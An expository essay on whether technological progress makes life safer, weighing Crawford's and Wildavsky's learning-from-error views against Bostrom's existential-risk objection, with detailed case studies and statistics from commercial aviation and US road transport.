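# Safety improvements as products of technological progress

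## The claim that progress brings safety, and the main objection to it

People in industrial countries run a much smaller risk of an early death than their great-grandparents did. At the start of the twentieth century, about 1,620 of every 100,000 Americans died each year. In 2003 about 840 did, although the population had grown older. The death rate from accidents fell by half over roughly the same period, and infant deaths fell from 140 per 1,000 births to 7. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky collected these figures for an encyclopedia entry on risk at Econlib, an online economics library. The declines happened while Americans were taking up cars, aircraft, synthetic chemicals and nuclear reactors, all of which brought hazards of their own.

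Some writers conclude that technological progress brings safety. They explain that people use a new technology, it hurts some of them, and others find out why and fix it. The main objection is that this way of learning needs survivors, so it may have worked for boilers and cars and still fail for a technology whose worst accident could kill millions of people, or everyone.

### Counts and rates

Whether an activity has become safer depends partly on how one measures safety. A death count is the number of people the activity kills in a given period. An exposure-adjusted rate is that number divided by the amount of activity, such as flights, miles driven or workers employed. Suppose a country's airlines make 1 million flights in a year and crashes kill 100 people. Thirty years later they make 20 million flights and crashes kill 200. The count has doubled, but the rate has dropped from 100 deaths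 per million flights to 10.

An activity can have a high death rate but cause few deaths. The Wildavskys list an annual death rate of 2,000 per 100,000 astronauts from shuttle accidents, against 15 per 100,000 people from motor vehicle accidents. Yet the two shuttle disasters killed 14 people in total, while cars kill tens of thousands of Americans every year. Someone deciding whether to become an astronaut should look at the rate, but a transport ministry should also consider the total number of deaths.

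Rates can mislead too. Deaths per head of population may fall because people give up a dangerous activity, even if the activity is no safer. Rates based on past deaths also leave out accidents that have not happened yet. This omission is minor for cars, which crash every day, but serious for a technology that might fail once, very badly.

### Crawford's argument

In *Towards a philosophy of safety*, Jason Crawford argues that safety is part of progress. He first posted the essay as a *Draft for comment* and then revised it. Crawford writes The Roots of Progress, a newsletter about the history and philosophy of progress, where he finished serialising *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* in October 2025. MIT Press is to publish a revised version of the manifesto.

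Crawford thinks people define progress too narrowly, as gains in speed, power and cost, so they see safety as something outside progress that slows it down. He counts safety as another way a technology can improve. Engineers fitted steam engines with pressure valves and machine tools with guards, surgeons adopted antiseptics, and inventors developed the railway air brake and the sprinkler system mainly to save lives. Drug testing is a harder case because it delays new medicines and makes them more expensive. Crawford answers that better testing is itself an advance in pharmacology, since a century ago companies sold drugs that nobody had tested even on animals.

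Crawford accepts that safety trades off against other things people want. But the makers of a technology have to give up something else for safety only when they are already getting as much of everything as current knowledge allows, a limit economists call the Pareto frontier. New technology can move this frontier. Electric light, for example, was brighter and more convenient than oil or gas lamps and started fewer fires, so households did not have to choose between good light and safety. Without such gains, Crawford expects societies to be too cautious about some risks and not cautious enough about others. He thinks the burdens of American airport screening outweigh its benefits, and that precautions against leaks from pathogen laboratories may be too weak.

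Engineers have to aim for safety, because technological progress doesn't bring it automatically. Crawford also gives much of the credit for safety improvements to law, training, incident reporting and incentives, such as the workers' compensation laws that gave factory owners a financial reason to prevent injuries.

The thesis is partly a matter of definition, since it counts safety as a dimension of progress. Even under that definition, a particular technology can become less safe. A reader of Crawford's draft pointed out that military engineers protect one side by making it easier to harm the other. Whether a given technology became safer, and why, has to be answered from its history rather than from the definition.

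Crawford also concedes that in the past, "accidents happen, people die, and then we figure out what went wrong". His examples support this. American lawmakers, for instance, tightened the rules on medicines after journalists had exposed fraud in the patent medicine trade, when the public had already been taking the products for years. He wants safety work to become proactive because it makes sense to tolerate less risk from new technology as everyday dangers shrink, and because more powerful technology can do more damage when it fails. He writes that engineered pandemics and rogue AI may be even more dangerous than nuclear war.

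Crawford acknowledges that this will be hard. At first, nobody guessed that X-rays, which people can neither see nor feel, might be harmful. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin's antibiotic properties, foresaw that bacteria could evolve resistance to it, but doctors overprescribed it anyway. Crawford's remedies are mostly specific to each field. He favours developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against, an approach known as differential technology development. He would also accept bans on research if they are narrow or temporary, like the pause that biologists observed while they organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

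### Why taking risks might make life safer

Crawford mostly describes a pattern. The Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had a theory of what causes it, which he summarized in a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident seemed to refute his earlier article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All".

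In his letter *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) maintained that safety is "a dynamic product of learning from error over time". The first models of anything are unreliable. Users find the faults, makers remove them, and the next generation of users benefits. If a society permits fewer trials, it makes fewer mistakes, learns less, and leaves more faults in place. Wildavsky opposed a rule he called trial without error, under which nobody may try a thing until they have shown it to be harmless. He thought the steam engine would never have passed this test. He also argued that proving no harm will occur is ruinously expensive, since one has to rule out each imaginable harm in turn, and that doing nothing is also risky because existing hazards go on killing people.

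The process Wildavsky had in mind, called the learning cycle, has five steps: people use a technology, it fails, someone investigates, someone makes a correction, and the correction spreads to other users. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates dangerous technologies, gives a small example from the history of pesticides. American fruit growers began spraying inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. The growers doubted this. Entomologists then enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers to spray only after the blossom was over, and the growers quickly complied because their crop depended on the bees.

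The same chemicals are also an example of the cycle running slowly. Arsenic from the sprays built up in orchard soil. A few early tests were worrying, but more reassuring results got more publicity, and spraying immediately increased harvests. By the 1920s, the soil in some orchards contained 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and growers struggled to keep newly planted trees alive. Researchers looked for alternatives only after arsenic had been accumulating for half a century.

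Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing harms, from resilience, which means coping with harms after they occur. Resilience takes general-purpose resources such as wealth, knowledge and organisation. He wanted both and said the question was how to balance them, but in *Searching for Safety* (1988) he strongly favoured resilience. He argued that anticipation works only when people can predict the harm and also know an effective remedy. If either condition is missing, preventive measures tend to use up resources or do damage themselves. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Wildavsky and Nichols gave the example of reactors in which one safety system may interfere with another.

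*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a respectful but critical review of the book by the sociologist James Short (1990), summarises the theory as resting on three principles. The first is that nobody can be certain of the effects of a change. The second is that the same acts and objects bring both safety and harm, so one cannot ban the harm alone. The third, which Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, is that the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks. For example, an economy adapts because individual firms are free to fail.

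Short granted that long-term safety requires some initial risk, but he objected to what Wildavsky built on that premise. Short said Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and gave little attention to who suffers the errors and who enjoys the improvements. This is a serious moral objection, though a society could be both unfair in this way and safer on average. Short also objected to Wildavsky's assumption that companies will correct faults because it is profitable, which he said has not often survived empirical inquiry. He added that governments and unions cut corners too. He thought Wildavsky undervalued basic science, which lets people foresee harms they have not yet suffered, and public health monitoring, much of which governments undertook before any particular disaster. Finally, Short warned that damage to the biosphere might be nearing a point beyond which it cannot recover.

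The complaint about incentives applies most strongly to Wildavsky's politics. He believed that decentralised capitalism was the best system for learning from mistakes, and Rothenberg (1993), in *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, also doubted that freer markets and less regulation would deliver the safety he promised. But one can accept his theory of learning without his politics, because a government inspector can investigate a failure and a law can spread the correction. The remark about thresholds is more troubling because it concerns errors that neither markets nor laws get a chance to correct.

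### The objection from existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized that point in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk is endurable if those affected can recover or find ways of coping, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this standard, the world wars and the Black Death were endurable for humanity as a whole, though not for the people they killed.

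A global catastrophe is less severe. It kills a large share of humanity, but recovery remains possible. Writers set different thresholds, and some use the death of a tenth of the world's population.

Bostrom objected that people cannot learn to handle existential disasters by trial and error, because by definition there is no second attempt. Human institutions and instincts for handling danger developed through repeated experience of fires, epidemics, wars and accidents, which left survivors who could learn from them. For existential risks, waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage is, in his word, "unworkable". People have to foresee the threat and pay for prevention before they have any experience of it. He added that they will be tempted to pay too little, because safety from extinction is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute.

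Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice requires parts that can fail separately, because people can learn from the failure of one firm or design only if the rest of the system survives it. *Searching for Safety* itself advises sampling the unknown "in small doses", which is sensible as long as the technology comes in small doses.

"If experience is unsafe, only theory is left," Wildavsky wrote in the 1979 letter. He meant it as a complaint about anticipation. The harms people can imagine vastly outnumber the harms that occur, so a society that relies on theory will spend without limit on dangers that never arrive. But the sentence also describes the position in which Bostrom's argument leaves anyone facing an existential risk. Before the first atomic explosion, there was some concern that it might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists could not settle the matter by trial, so they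 had to rely on calculation. The feared reaction turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because people must act on what they know.

Commenting on Crawford's draft, Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, recommended Wildavsky's work as the fullest treatment of the subject. He quoted several passages against trial without error and said he was extending the framework to AI in his next book. Crawford largely agreed, but made an exception for catastrophic risks, where he wrote that no error is acceptable, and existential ones, where there is "literally no way to learn or recover from mistakes". He argued that worse risks need more analysis and planning in advance.

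Wildavsky's position partly survives this objection. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and in the letter he proposed guarding in advance against the likeliest or most dangerous evils and leaving the rest to resilience. Bostrom's argument applies in full only to a terminal failure. Smaller failures and near misses may come first and offer lessons, and survivors of a global catastrophe could also learn from it, though the harm would be appalling. Much therefore depends on whether a technology's small failures resemble its large ones, and on how good the available theory is.

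In a favorable review of *Searching for Safety* in the Cato Institute's *Book Reviews*, Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory observed that anticipation works well for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic, but is difficult or impossible for unfamiliar ones. Anticipation is therefore least reliable for new technologies that threaten human survival, because they are unfamiliar, yet it is also most necessary for them, because their accidents would be catastrophic.

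### Restraint, and a middle course

If neither experience nor theory can be trusted to make a technology safe, one option is not to build it. Crawford and Wildavsky both resist this as a general policy, and some critics think the people who study existential risk do too. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant school in that field treats a permanent halt in technological development as a catastrophe in itself, which biases its members against restraint. Their main example is *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next hundred years, yet recommends research on making advanced AI safe over delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp want the options to include moratoria and public deliberation, and want many more people to have a say in which risks are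 worth taking.

They have a point against Crawford's rule that bans should be narrow or temporary. If a technology could kill everyone, and nobody knew how to make it safe, it is hard to see why a ban on it would have to be either. Wildavsky would reply that people can imagine such a danger in almost anything new, and that those who forgo a technology are left with whatever hazards it would have reduced. Which side is right in a given case depends on how well-founded the fear is.

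Morone and Woodhouse found American regulators already working somewhere in between. They looked at toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, and pieced together a common strategy that no agency had followed completely. Under this strategy, regulators first set cautious limits on the damage an error can do. They then test for the danger deliberately, starting with the most important uncertainties, instead of waiting for accidents. They also learn from the mishaps that happen anyway, and tighten or relax the limits as knowledge improves. Morone and Woodhouse credited this approach with some of the country's success in avoiding a civilian technological catastrophe up to 1988, but admitted that luck might also explain it and that some of the harm might not have surfaced yet.

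### Five questions

Technologies differ in how well the learning cycle works on them, and five questions bring out most of the difference.

1. How often does it fail? Frequent failures give investigators plenty to study and make any improvement visible in the rate. If a technology fails once in a century, decades without an accident are weak evidence that it is safe.

2. Can people recover from the worst failure? This is Bostrom's distinction between endurable and terminal harm, and it has local versions. A contaminated aquifer can take centuries to renew itself.

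3. Do people see the harm soon and trace it to its cause? The beekeepers did. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and the evidence on lead and asbestos took longer. Sheer numbers get in the way as well: by the 1980s American companies were using more than sixty thousand chemicals, far more than anyone could watch closely.

4. Do past failures resemble future ones? Small meteor impacts help astronomers estimate the odds of a large one. Bostrom noted that most existential risks have no such milder precedent, and a new design or a deliberate attacker can make old lessons useless.

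5. Does someone have both the power and a reason to make the correction? In the 1920s American apples carried so much arsenic that the British government threatened to ban them, after which the shippers' association limited the arsenic on fruit for export. Fruit for American consumers improved more gradually, and the farm lobby in Congress kept residues at home above the levels that Britain allowed.

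## Commercial aviation

Between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight. Between 2018 and 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, so the risk had fallen about 39-fold. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jan Reig Torra published these worldwide figures in 2024. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the full series:

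| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
| --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by about 7% a year, halving every decade. Deaths also fell, although far more people now fly. Before 2000, crashes typically killed about 1,000 passengers a year, according to Cirium, an aviation data company. The annual average was 680 in the 2000s, 304 in the 2010s and about 137 from 2020 to 2024, though airlines flew less during the pandemic.

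Barnett's series covers accidents and deliberate attacks. It excludes deaths resulting from Covid-19 transmission aboard aircraft, which he and Reig Torra separately estimated at about 4,760 worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. Single years vary too much to show a trend. For example, air travel killed 12 people in 2017 and 473 in 2018, according to an MIT News article on an earlier paper by Barnett. Barnett says his figures do not explain the decline.

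### Why boardings, and where flying is still dangerous

Many published figures divide deaths by miles flown, which makes it easy to compare aircraft with cars. Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, argued that this is misleading because the danger is mostly in takeoff and landing. Of the 15 scheduled domestic jet flights in the United States that had fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006, only one was cruising when the trouble began. A long flight is about as risky as a short one because the extra time is mainly spent cruising. Flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is roughly three times as dangerous as flying nonstop, though the distance is almost the same. If airlines switched to longer routes, deaths per mile would fall without any flight becoming safer.

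Airline safety varies widely between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record. In the top two groups, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil, about one passenger died per 80 million boardings in 2018–2022. In the third group, which contains all other countries, the death rate was 36.5 times that of the top group, though it had roughly halved there as well. Barnett remarked that these countries could in theory improve faster than the leaders by applying lessons others have already learned.

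Deaths can also rise while accidents become rarer, as they did in 2025. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights that year. The rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. Two crashes, of Air India flight 171 and PSA Airlines flight 5342, accounted for 77% of those deaths. Most of the other accidents were events such as tail strikes and landing gear faults, which damage aircraft but rarely kill anyone. A few disasters can therefore raise the death toll sharply while barely changing the accident rate. Over five-year periods, which smooth out some of the chance variation, fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

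### How a crash leads to a correction

Aviation does well on most of the five questions. Crashes used to be common, and even the worst kill hundreds of people rather than millions. Airliners carry two flight recorders, one for measurements such as speed and altitude, and the other for sounds in the cockpit, so investigators usually have evidence even when nobody survives.

An international treaty, the Chicago Convention, requires the country where an airliner crashes to investigate. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this. Because it neither regulates airlines nor directs air traffic, it has less reason to protect those who do. The NTSB determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also runs air traffic control, has that power. It can issue an airworthiness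 directive, a legally binding order to inspect or alter every aircraft of a given type, and foreign regulators often adopt these directives, so the correction reaches airlines that have never had such an accident.

Confidential reporting lets investigators study mistakes that hurt nobody, as well as accidents. Pilots, mechanics and controllers describe their own errors, and in return they are usually not punished if the error was unintentional. Investigators can then learn about a hazard from the people involved, who might not have survived an accident.

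### Metal fatigue in the Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets. Nobody knew the cause, so de Havilland's engineers proposed more than 60 modifications to parts that looked weak, according to This Day in Aviation. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and four days later the British authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

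Salvage crews using underwater television cameras had raised 70% of the Elba wreck by the end of August, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Meanwhile, engineers at Farnborough put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of flight, while jacks flexed the wings. Water barely compresses, so a failing cabin would split instead of exploding, and the engineers could examine the damage. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that the rig could reproduce the strain of a three-hour flight in five minutes. After the equivalent of 9,000 hours in the air, the cabin's skin gave way near a window because of metal fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. The official inquiry also attributed the Elba crash to metal fatigue, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955), but it could not be certain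 about Naples because nobody could recover the wreckage.

Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that engineers already knew about fatigue. De Havilland had even tested part of a cabin for it. But the company had already used the same piece for a strength test at much higher pressure, which had stretched the metal at the window corners and made it slower to crack, so the fatigue result was falsely reassuring. A British rule revised in 1956 prevented this by requiring repeated-load tests on a complete pressure cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

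The Comet's designers had relied on "safe-life" design, which gives each critical part a fixed working life. Wanhill, Molent and Barter list the Comet crashes as a milestone on the way to fail-safe design, in which the rest of the structure can carry the load after one part breaks. The government set aside several Comet fuselages for research, and *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reports tests on one of them.

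The benefit is hard to quantify because there had been too few cabin failures to establish a rate. The redesigned Comet 4 entered service in 1958 and flew for decades without a repeat of the disaster. Fatigue remained a hazard. In 1988 a large section of roof tore off an old Boeing 737 over Hawaii, killing a flight attendant, but the rest of the fuselage held together and the pilots landed the plane.

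### Flying into the ground

In a "controlled flight into terrain", the crew of a working aircraft fly it into the ground or a mountain without realising the danger until too late. After a series of these crashes killed hundreds of people in the late 1960s, a study concluded that a timely warning would have prevented most of them, according to Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety*. The Canadian engineer Donald Bateman developed a device that sounded an alarm if the aircraft was sinking too fast or the ground was rising too quickly. It used a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below.

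TWA flight 514 did not have the device when it hit a mountain west of Washington on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board, according to the pilots' association AOPA. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. The discovery of that near miss helped persuade the FAA and NASA to set up a national confidential reporting system in 1976.

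According to Potter's *Terrain Awareness Warning System (TAWS)* (2006), the United States has required ground-proximity warnings on airliners since 1974. The first version could not detect terrain ahead, so it gave little warning of a steep slope. A later version compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and warns the crew of terrain ahead. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that, as of early 2009, no aircraft with this system working had flown into terrain. That record ended in 2010, when an Airblue crew ignored repeated warnings and flew into hills near Islamabad, killing 152 people.

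Estimates of the overall decline depend on the years and aircraft they cover. The Flight Safety Foundation cites an Airbus analysis in which the rate of these crashes fell sevenfold between 1997 and 2017. The National Business Aviation Association credits the newer system with a 98% reduction among airlines over two decades (NBAA, 2026). Neither figure separates the effect of the warnings from that of other changes, and the Foundation also credits electronic cockpit displays, which made navigation more accurate.

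FlightGlobal's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall* reported that the risk of terrain crashes fell in those regions, where the newer warnings were compulsory, but that Bateman found no change since 1975 in many parts of Asia, South America and Africa. Bateman had an obvious interest in the device's success, and the safer regions differed in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with the warnings reducing the risk. *Did Technology Improve Safety?* found that terrain crashes increased as aviation grew and that the situation improved after warnings became mandatory on commercial aircraft. Most of the crashes it examined involved private and other general aviation aircraft, many of which the mandate did not cover.

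### From crashes to precursors

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and in 1997 regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to achieve it. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who had taken part, described the team's methods in AeroSafety World (2007).

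The team began with the types of accident that killed the most people. For crashes into terrain, its analysts took ten well-documented investigations, traced the sequence of events in each and marked every point where someone could have prevented the crash, which produced 106 possible measures. A second group discarded those that were impractical or too expensive and turned the best into eight projects with deadlines and named organisations to carry them out. Other groups did the same for landing accidents and loss of control.

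This method left fewer accidents to study. The FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) explains that by 2016 American airlines had few accidents and no common causes among them. The team therefore turned to precursors, the errors and faults that could lead to a crash but usually do not.

Two kinds of data serve this purpose. Onboard recorders log up to 3,000 measurements per flight, and FlightGlobal described software that compared the previous day's flights with 1,000 earlier ones to find anything unusual. Crew reports add what the people involved saw and thought. In 2017, an airline crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it themselves. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the crew saw only the taxiway lights. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), their account let others quickly remove a hazard that might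 have misled the next crew. The same programmes showed that terrain warnings sometimes went off on safe approaches, so pilots learned to discount them. The team worked out what triggered the false alarms, and pilots then reported fewer of them.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Dillingham (2012), in *Aviation Safety*, told Congress that the recorded rate of controllers' errors around airports had nearly doubled between 2008 and 2011. Over the same years, the FAA had introduced confidential reporting for controllers and removed their names from its database, so it was unclear whether controllers were making more mistakes or reporting more of them. Even accident counts can mislead. Barnett and a colleague found that, from 1990 to 1996, major American airlines with more nonfatal accidents tended to have lower passenger death rates. A near miss is useful mainly for what studying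 it reveals about a hazard.

Precursor data also come from the aircraft and procedures already in use. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) warns of changes so novel that nobody can assess their risks from current data. For these changes, aviation again relies on analysis and tests before the first flight.

### What the 83% figure means

The FAA says that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. This measure weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, so a crash with no survivors counts as one full planeload. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), for example, counts 65 accidents as a total of 13.9 planeloads.

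The 83% cannot be a simple comparison of 1998 with 2008, because American airline accidents killed one person in 1998 and three in 2008, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. Deaths reached 531 in 2001 and 52 in 2009. Because the totals vary so much, the result depends heavily on how they are averaged. FlightGlobal reported a 65% fall in the fatal accident rate by September 2006, using a three-year rolling average. Matthews gave 73% for 2007, but that was the team's own estimate of how much its projects would have reduced the risk of past accidents, rather than an observed decline.

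Sources also disagree about how much credit the team deserves. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements* attributes the whole 83% to the team's measures. The FAA usually credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Worldwide risk was halving every decade anyway. The team also started after an unusually bad run of crashes, so some improvement was likely without it, although its 1987–1996 baseline included calmer years.

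Safety did improve. Barnett estimated that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident on a scheduled domestic jet flight in a developed country fell from one in 13 million in the 1990s to one in 70 million in 2000–2006. The team very probably contributed, mainly by promoting terrain warnings, but none of these figures measures how much.

### When the lessons arrive too late

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. On 28 October 2018, the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crew regained control and landed with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Their maintenance report left out important details, and the aircraft flew again the next morning with a different crew and crashed, killing 189 people.

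Data from the recorders pointed to the sensor and the software within days. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The new software was still not ready on 10 March 2019, when the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the United States two days after that. Unlike the airline that resumed Comet flights without knowing the cause, the authorities largely knew what was wrong with the MAX but misjudged how long they could wait for a fix.

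On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with PSA Airlines flight 5342 near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people in the country's deadliest aviation accident since 2001. Warnings had come years before the crash. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) put much of the blame on the FAA and the Army. A helicopter route ran beneath the approach to one of the runways, and a helicopter over the riverbank at the highest permitted altitude would pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner.

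Jennifer Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony she gave to Congress in 2026 as the board's chairwoman, listed the evidence that had accumulated:

- Radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 contained 4,067 encounters in which a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of an airplane. In 348 of them the gap was 500 feet or less.
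- Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes from February 2020 to October 2024.
- An automated FAA system flagged 874 possible hazards in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none as a near midair collision.

After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a working group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of the route. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors had not adopted it. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground.

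Homendy's testimony explains why so much data did not lead to a correction. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", and before the crash it had not used the radar data to look for close encounters. Its reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Helicopter operators often did not know they had set off collision alarms in airliners, and the Army had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data. Controllers had grown used to squeezing in more traffic, an attitude their operations manager called "make it work", and each flight without a collision made the arrangement seem safer.

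The FAA removed that section of the route from its charts on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the crash and three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB. The controllers had first asked for a change more than a decade earlier.

The lessons of some accidents never reach other airlines because countries do not finish or publish the investigation. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations. The proportion was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa. African airlines had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025, at 7.86 per million flights. Africa also accounts for most of the accidents since 2018 that IATA could not assign to a precise category, often because it had too little information.

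## Road transport

Motor vehicles killed 4,079 people in the United States in 1913 and 39,254 in 2024. Deaths per mile driven fell by a factor of 33 over that period, but total deaths rose almost tenfold because Americans drove about 320 times as far. These figures come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026).

| Measure | 1913 | 1937 | 2024 | Change, 1937–2024 |
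| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 4,079 | 37,819 | 39,254 | +4% |
| Per 100 million miles | 39.8 | 14.0 | 1.19 | −91% |
| Per 100,000 vehicles | 324 | 126 | 13.2 | −90% |
| Per 100,000 people | about 4 | 30.8 | 12.6 | −59% |

The per-person rates for 1937 and 2024 come from a nonprofit, the National Safety Council, which uses a broader definition and counted 42,789 deaths in 2024. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, 1937 was the worst year by this measure. The risk per person has more than halved since 1937 but has tripled since 1913, when few people owned a car. Driving became far safer per mile, but people also drove more, which offset much of the improvement.

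The decline has also stalled. Deaths per 100 million miles reached a low of 1.08 in 2014 and climbed to 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, estimates 36,640 deaths and a rate of 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That rate is slightly higher than in 2014, despite eleven years of newer and better-equipped cars. For the first quarter of 2026, the agency estimates 7,770 deaths, 4.3% fewer than a year earlier. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* reports a 2% fall in deaths, to 18,460, for the first half of the year.

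Road crashes killed about 1.19 million people worldwide in 2021, 5% fewer than in 2010, according to the World Health Organization's 2023 status report. About nine in ten of the deaths were in low- and middle-income countries.

### What made driving safer

Road crashes are common enough for researchers to learn from them statistically, whereas air crash investigators examine accidents individually. NHTSA has kept a census of fatal crashes since 1975, and its analysts have used it to test safety devices one at a time, usually by comparing cars built just before and just after a manufacturer added the device.

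*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) combined these results to estimate how much of the improvement in road safety came from the vehicles. It covered people riding in cars and light trucks, whose death rate per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012.

In a shorter paper on the same study, Kahane illustrates the method with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 equipment. Steering columns that collapse on impact reduce such deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts reduce the remainder by 42%, to 510, and air bags reduce that by 25.3%, to 381. Kahane ran the calculation in reverse, starting with the actual deaths and working out how many more people would have died as each device was hypothetically removed from the car, newest first.

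By this method, vehicle technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of them, more than half. Collapsible steering columns saved about 80,000. Frontal air bags saved about 43,000, only slightly more than the number saved by stronger door locks and hinges, which keep people from being thrown out. The average vehicle on the road in 2012 had a 56% lower risk of occupant death than one from 1960, given the same driver, road and mileage. All other causes together reduced the death rate by 57%. Multiplying the remaining 44% and 43% gives about 19% of the original rate, which is the overall fall of 81%.

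NHTSA has since extended the work in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*. According to Collision Repair Magazine, the new total is more than 860,000 deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019, with social benefits of $17.3 trillion and costs of about $1 trillion.

The other causes had most of their effect early. Between 1965 and 1975, the government completed many of the Interstate highways, more women (who have fewer fatal crashes) began driving to work, and speed limits dropped to 55 miles per hour nationwide. There was also a demographic change, as the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years. From 1983 to 2012, these causes reduced the death rate by only about a sixth, while better vehicles and wider belt use halved it.

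Kahane did not estimate the separate contributions of roads, medicine and driver behaviour, which ageing and migration make hard to distinguish. The share of deaths involving alcohol-impaired driving fell from more than 40% in 1984 to 31% in 2012. Other researchers have estimated the effects of individual measures more directly. MacKenzie and colleagues (2006) compared American hospitals and found that adults severely injured in road crashes or by other causes were 25% less likely to die within a year if treated at a specialised trauma centre. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) studied graduated licensing, which at first bars teenagers from driving late at night or with several young passengers. Strong programmes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds, perhaps because some teenagers had only postponed learning to drive.

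### How much of it took a law

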